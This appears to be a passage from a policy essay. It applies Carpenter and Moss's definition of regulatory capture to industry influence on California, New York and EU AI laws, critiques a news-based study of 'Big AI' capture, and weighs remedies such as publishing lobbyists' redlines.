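Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* explains why the public often doesn't fill the gap. The public's total stake may be large, but each person's share is small, so few people organize. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull's more hopeful finding that consumers and other scattered groups organize more often than this theory predicts and gain influence from their legitimacy. Colorado's labor and consumer coalition, which saved the right to a human appeal, is an example. Lawmakers can use rivalry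 between companies to test technical claims, but they also need to hear from someone outside the industry.

### What counts as capture

The most useful test comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. In the introduction to the same book, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, through that industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should show three things:

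- **A public interest:** an account of what would serve the public, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be wrong.
- **A shift:** a change in policy away from that account and toward what the industry wants.
- **A cause:** deliberate industry action that plausibly produced an appreciable part of the shift.

A company's motive to capture a regulator doesn't prove that it did. Carpenter and Moss compare motive to a quarrel between a murder victim and his son, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. An industry's gain from a decision doesn't prove capture either. In 1927 US radio regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision, and that there is no evidence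 the stations exerted improper influence.

The hardest part is defining the public interest. Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but most of the other goals came up in only a few. Engstrom (2013) points out that a capture claim also requires working out what policy would have looked like without the alleged influence, which is difficult.

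In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as a measure of the public interest. That works for an agency carrying out a law, but legislators writing a new bill have no statute to compare it with. They can instead use the bill's stated purpose or the advice of an independent panel. For example, the experts Newsom convened in 2024 favored independent evaluation of AI developers, and legislators then dropped the audits from SB 53. That change moved the bill away from an account of the public interest that no company wrote.

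Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

> net value = benefits − costs − loss from capture

Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million a year to follow. If industry's edits reduce the benefits by $30 million, the rule still has a net benefit of $30 million a year, and the capture is weak. If they reduce the benefits by $70 million, the rule costs $10 million a year more than it saves, and the capture is strong. Weak capture is a reason to repair a law rather than repeal it. Companies sometimes argue for repealing a flawed law, even when they requested the edits that caused the flaws.

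Information capture can be a serious problem without meeting Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how participants can gain control of a rule by burying officials and other groups in technical material. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody intends to manipulate them.

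Officials are persuaded in the ordinary way when they are given a reason that they can examine and would be willing to defend in public. They simply agree when they already wanted the change, as Governor Polis seems to have in Colorado. Persuasion is harder to tell from capture when officials spend so much time with an industry that they adopt its outlook and sincerely believe that helping it helps the public. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture and apply the same test to it, so these officials are captured only if companies set out to bring this about for their own benefit and the public lost by it.

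### Do large developers want rules that hurt small ones?

Critics sometimes make the reverse charge, that big companies ask for strict rules to burden smaller rivals. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. For example, if a safety program costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a firm with $10 billion in revenue and 25% at a startup with $20 million.

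In the AI cases, companies mostly do not appear to be seeking rules that shut out competitors. Anthropic welcomed SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and proposed the $10 million floor in SB 1047 that would have protected startups. A majority of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. The team also doubts that some companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, are sincere when they complain about capture. Moss and Carpenter likewise think that pressure to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture, is now probably much more common than pressure to build barriers against competitors.

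Trade associations made the request that best fits the charge that large companies use regulation to burden smaller rivals. They objected to SB 53's revenue threshold and asked legislators to judge developers by their models' risk instead of their size, which would have given some small companies duties that the associations' largest members already had. But the associations opposed the whole bill, the expert panel had raised the same concern about size-based thresholds, and legislators refused the request.

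Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to judge, because the company already had a safety plan and the law would make rivals write one too. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal cotton-dust rules once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that broad public support, inertia or the difficulty of changing any federal policy could also explain the silence. Anthropic's support would likewise make sense both for a company protecting its position and for one that thinks safety plans are a good idea, and we can't tell from its public letters which motive mattered more.

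### Applying the test to four clauses

The table applies the test to a clause from each of four cases.

| Clause | Did it depart from the public interest? | Did industry cause it? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Controlling factor" in state hiring bills | Yes, if the goal was to check influential software for bias | Workday promoted it, but its origin is unknown | An attempt to narrow the bills that failed |
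| $10 million floor for modified models in SB 1047 | Probably not | Almost certainly | Persuasion |
| Narrower incident definition in New York | Yes | Probably in part | Closest to capture, but not proven |
| EU exemption for assistive systems | Only in letting companies judge themselves | Unclear | Too little evidence |

The bills were meant to make companies check decision software for bias. The "controlling factor" definition is a step backward from that goal because it lets an employer avoid those checks by having a manager formally approve each rejection. But nobody has shown who first wrote the clause or what broader text it replaced. Workday's intent is also uncertain, because it had a reasonable case for treating informed human decision-makers differently, even if the clause reflected that case poorly. The six bills died, so regulation did not change.

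Of the four cases, the floor in SB 1047 has the best evidence that a company caused the change, since legislators adopted Anthropic's own figure and the bill's author credited the company. But the change lacks the shift from the public's interest to the company's that capture requires. The original developer would have remained responsible for modified models below the floor, so the public would not have lost all protection. Anthropic gained little, since it was one of those developers.

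Even a modification costing less than $10 million might be dangerous, so that threshold was arguably too high. The July text had the same weakness, because its computing threshold cost even more to reach at the prices of the time.

Under New York's amended act, a developer has to report a theft of model weights only after someone is hurt, so the state can lose the early warning that legislators had voted for. The text the legislature first passed is one account of the public interest. The bipartisan sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also chose to count thefts before any injury.

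Industry's part is harder to prove. California's legislators had narrowed their definition of an incident to address the opposition's concerns, and AI companies then urged Governor Hochul to move closer to California's law. But nobody has published a request from a company to count thefts only after they cause harm, and New York may have adopted the narrower definition only because it came with the rest of California's text. Carpenter and Moss also think that a change made by elected officials is less likely to be capture than one made by an agency alone. If this was capture, it was probably weak, because the law still requires safety plans and reports. The unreleased correspondence on SB 53 could settle much of the question.

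The EU AI Act aims both to promote the use of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Exempting software that, for example, drafts a job description fits both aims, especially since the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Letting providers decide whether their own systems qualify is more doubtful. Parliament's 2023 text would have let a national authority object, but the final Act required only a written assessment and registration, a change that favored industry. OpenAI asked in its paper for an exemption of this general kind but, as far as the published extracts show, did not ask for companies to judge themselves. The exchange that removed the authority's role is not public.

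The later dispute over registration is better documented, because two trade associations had asked in writing for the duty to be removed before the Commission proposed deleting it. If Parliament and the Council had agreed to the deletion, the case that this was capture would have been stronger than for any of the four clauses.

### What 100 news articles can prove

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They conclude that policymakers should treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency.

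Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation, and the team built its list of mechanisms from those discussions and earlier research. The team first tried the list on 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the experts had collected. It then gathered 24,629 search results from the months around three global AI summits and the final EU negotiations on the AI Act, kept only Reuters stories, and sampled 75 of the 181 that seemed relevant. Two people read each article and marked every mechanism they saw.

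The two readers often disagreed. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanism in common in 35. They then settled each difference together and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. That makes the final list more careful, but a different pair of readers might well have produced a different one.

Lobbying also appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and the "revolving door" between government and industry in 24% and 5%. The experts had collected stories about regulation and regulatory capture, so they were bound to find plenty of both. The Reuters figures are probably too low. The team kept only headlines with certain words, such as "Musk", "summit" or "regulat-". "Lobby" was not among them, so a story headed "Lobbyists press senators on AI bill" would have been excluded. Neither set of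 figures is an estimate of how common lobbying is.

The labels' definitions are a bigger problem. Birhane and colleagues define lobbying as communication meant to influence an official's decision or win a favorable position, so any company's comment letter would qualify, whether it fixed a drafting error or removed most of the bill's substance. Another mechanism, "Disregard existing laws", covers alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law. Such breaches may be serious, but a company can break a law without having influenced anyone who wrote it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, most of the 249 instances would at best be evidence that industry acted. A researcher would still have to show what the public interest was, that policy shifted away from it, and that industry caused the shift.

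The researchers call their study descriptive and say that it can't measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affected regulation. One of them also said in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that they could not draw a causal relationship between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Their use of the word "emergency" is therefore based more on their wider reading and values than on the count. The list is still useful as a checklist for investigators, and it includes some tactics, such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule, that a search of comment letters alone would miss.

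When a reporter investigates one case, as Bloomberg Law did with the legislators' letter to the privacy agency and The Record did with Workday's model bill, the story can establish who sent what to whom, and sometimes what an official did with it. Adding up such stories is much less informative, because reporters write about disputes and leaks and seldom cover a clause that nobody fought over.

### Remedies and where governments have tried them

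The simplest remedy is to post every letter, redline and model bill that legislators or their staff receive, with its date and the version of the bill it addresses. Germany, the European Commission and at least ten US state legislatures already do part of this, though California's does not. In Brussels, publication let campaigners compare industry's submissions with the Digital Omnibus within about two months of the proposal, while Parliament could still change it. Parliament later kept the registration duty, though nobody has shown that the comparison persuaded it.

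Openness can also backfire. In the 1970s, Congress passed laws on public records, meetings and advisory groups to open up federal agencies. Wagner argues that a flood of technical material then made agency decisions obscure to everyone but insiders, because the law never required participants to filter what they sent. A legislature that publishes redlines could avoid some of this by requiring a short list of the exact changes requested, with a reason for each, though someone would still have to read it. Moss and Carpenter cite research on major cases in which weakly organized interests beat stronger ones after shocking stories appeared in the press. One was the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's vehement objections.

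Legislators could also publish a note with each amendment that names any outside group whose text they used. With such a note, the privacy agency would have known who wrote the letter that 18 legislators signed. It would also make cases like New York's incident definition much easier to judge. California does a crude version of this by naming a bill's outside sponsor in its bill analyses. But that practice did not reveal OpenAI's part in the framework behind SB 1119, and naming the sponsor doesn't show who wrote later amendments.

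The record would depend on legislators' honesty, and a lobbyist could still suggest wording by phone. Bagley warns more generally in *The Procedure Fetish* that procedural rules do less to prevent capture than lawyers assume and can make it worse. If each group had to file a long form for every suggested edit, a trade association could give the job to its staff, while a small privacy group might stop suggesting edits. The legislator who adopts the text should therefore be responsible for the record.

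Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. There is some evidence that in-house experts help agencies stay independent of industry. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture were more independent of the industries they regulate than the federal firearms bureau was of gun dealers. Cuéllar partly credits their scientific expertise. But the agencies differ in many other ways, and gun politics alone could explain much of the gap.

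New York's AI office is too new to assess. Large developers pay for it, which spares taxpayers the cost but could make the office wary of offending them. McCarty recommends careers for technical officials that don't depend on the industry they regulate. That would be difficult in AI, where companies can pay much more than governments.

**Money for public-interest commenters.** In California, a consumer group that makes a substantial contribution to a decision of the state's Public Utilities Commission can recover its costs from the utility, which passes them on to customers. A similar fund for AI bills could pay groups to read redlines and write replies. But the utility program pays only after the commission finds a contribution substantial, so a group has to fund the work itself first and may get nothing if its argument fails. Grants in advance would suit small groups better, but someone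 would have to choose the recipients, and companies would probably lobby over the choice.

Daniel Schwarcz's research, which Moss and Carpenter summarize, suggests that such programs work best when consumer representatives share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and advocacy, partly because companies fund some of the academics and think tanks that officials consult.

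Some of the groups that counter industry's influence are already publicly funded. Susan Webb Yackee's study of the US Department of Transportation found that comments from state and local officials may offset those from business. The 40 state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws were a similar counterweight in Congress. They had their own lawyers and a direct interest in keeping their states' powers. Few public officials have as strong a reason to read the definitions in a chatbot bill.
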